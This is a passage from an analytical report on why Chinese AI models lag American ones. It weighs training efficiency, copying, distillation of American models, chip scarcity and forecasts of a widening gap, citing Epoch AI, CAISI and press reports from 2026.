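Epoch AI doubts that more efficient training methods help Chinese developers much relative to American ones. American companies can adopt any method that DeepSeek publishes, and some improvements save more computing power as training runs get larger. Companies with more chips can also test more ideas. For example, Google and OpenAI were the first to develop modern language models based on the transformer (the standard design), scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Better methods can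 let a Chinese company build a strong model with few chips, but they would shorten its lag only if American companies were slower to use them.

Copying favours the follower more, because the leader has already found out what works. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI announced o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months. But copying still takes time. If a Chinese company learned everything about an American model on the day it came out, it would still need perhaps three months for a training run. Part of the measured lag would therefore exist even if both countries had the same chips.

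Distillation goes further than copying methods. In its loose modern sense, it means having a strong model write many answers and training another model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

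It doesn't take much data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch reckons could have provided 100 billion. The smaller models made from R1 show how much of its ability this transfers:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
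|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but less than half of its score in science. Savings measured on one benchmark are therefore a poor guide to general ability. Epoch guesses, weakly by its own account, that distillation reduces the computing power needed for broad ability several times, but less than tenfold. At 15-fold growth a year, a threefold saving would equal about five months of growth. That could be the largest single part of the explanation, but the evidence for the threefold figure is poor.

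Training on an American model's answers, known as distillation, isn't enough to overtake that model. A developer also needs to do its own reinforcement learning, which takes computing power. American companies can limit distillation by offering their best models only to selected customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and that hiding a model's reasoning steps also makes distillation harder. It cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek was struggling with such restrictions.

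### Where scarcity does appear

Chinese executives have complained openly about the chip shortage. In July 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of graphics cards and computing power "the most severe problem". Both men would benefit from looser controls. Liang also made his remark six months before DeepSeek released R1, so a company that says it is short of chips may still soon release a model close to the best.

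Wang was talking about AI adoption, where a chip shortage should appear before it does on benchmarks. A company trains its best model once but has to run it for every customer. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so serving about 100 trillion tokens with V4-Pro takes as much arithmetic as pre-training it on 33 trillion. Ten million people using 100,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in about 100 days. A company with too few chips could still train a model, but it would then have to limit its use or offer a smaller one.

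DeepSeek's prices give little sign of such limits. According to CAISI, V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it found most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. But a company can charge low prices and still turn customers away, so prices alone don't show how much capacity DeepSeek had.

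Publishing a model's weights also means that other people supply some of the chips needed to run it. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 chips, as any American company could. Wide use of Chinese models abroad is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies have enough chips. The shortage should most affect services that run inside China and work that outsiders never see, such as experiments that a developer doesn't have enough chips to run.

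### The argument that the effect is still to come

Some people who accept that the lag in models has been short expect it to grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of new chips, while Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that this could widen the gap in computing power in the near term, and therefore the gap between models. It also thought American developers might speed up their research by running more copies of the best AI systems, which could extend their lead in models even if their lead in chips didn't grow. Tang Jie of Zhipu had recently said the truth might be that "the gap is actually widening". He might have been playing down China's position to get more support, although he also had an incentive to promote his company.

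Events in the second half of 2026 give this argument some support. Kimi K3 ranked third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points on that index and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese scores, so the 18-point gap can't be compared directly with the July and September rankings. Tom's Hardware also warned that the lag might grow to nine months if defences against distillation held Chinese developers back.

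The main reply is that the lag had not clearly grown by mid-2026, more than three years after the controls of October 2022. In Epoch's data it has risen and fallen since 2023, and AISI found that it had shrunk on cyber tasks. Epoch guesses that the ratio between the two countries' computing power had not changed much either. Under the formula, a constant ratio produces a constant lag, however many chips the Americans add. Chinese developers may also find new ways to smuggle or rent chips, and in the longer run Chinese factories may supply more.

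People's impressions are a poor guide to which side is right. Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind, while people in Washington kept describing China as catching up. The gap seems small after each new Chinese release and large again after each American one.

The disagreement could last because, under the formula, the lag would grow slowly. If China's shortfall doubled every year and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, the lag would grow by only about three months a year. Epoch's and CAISI's estimates for the spring of 2026 already differ by up to four months. Someone would have to use the same method and the same kind of non-public tests for at least two years to distinguish a growing lag from the usual swings between releases.
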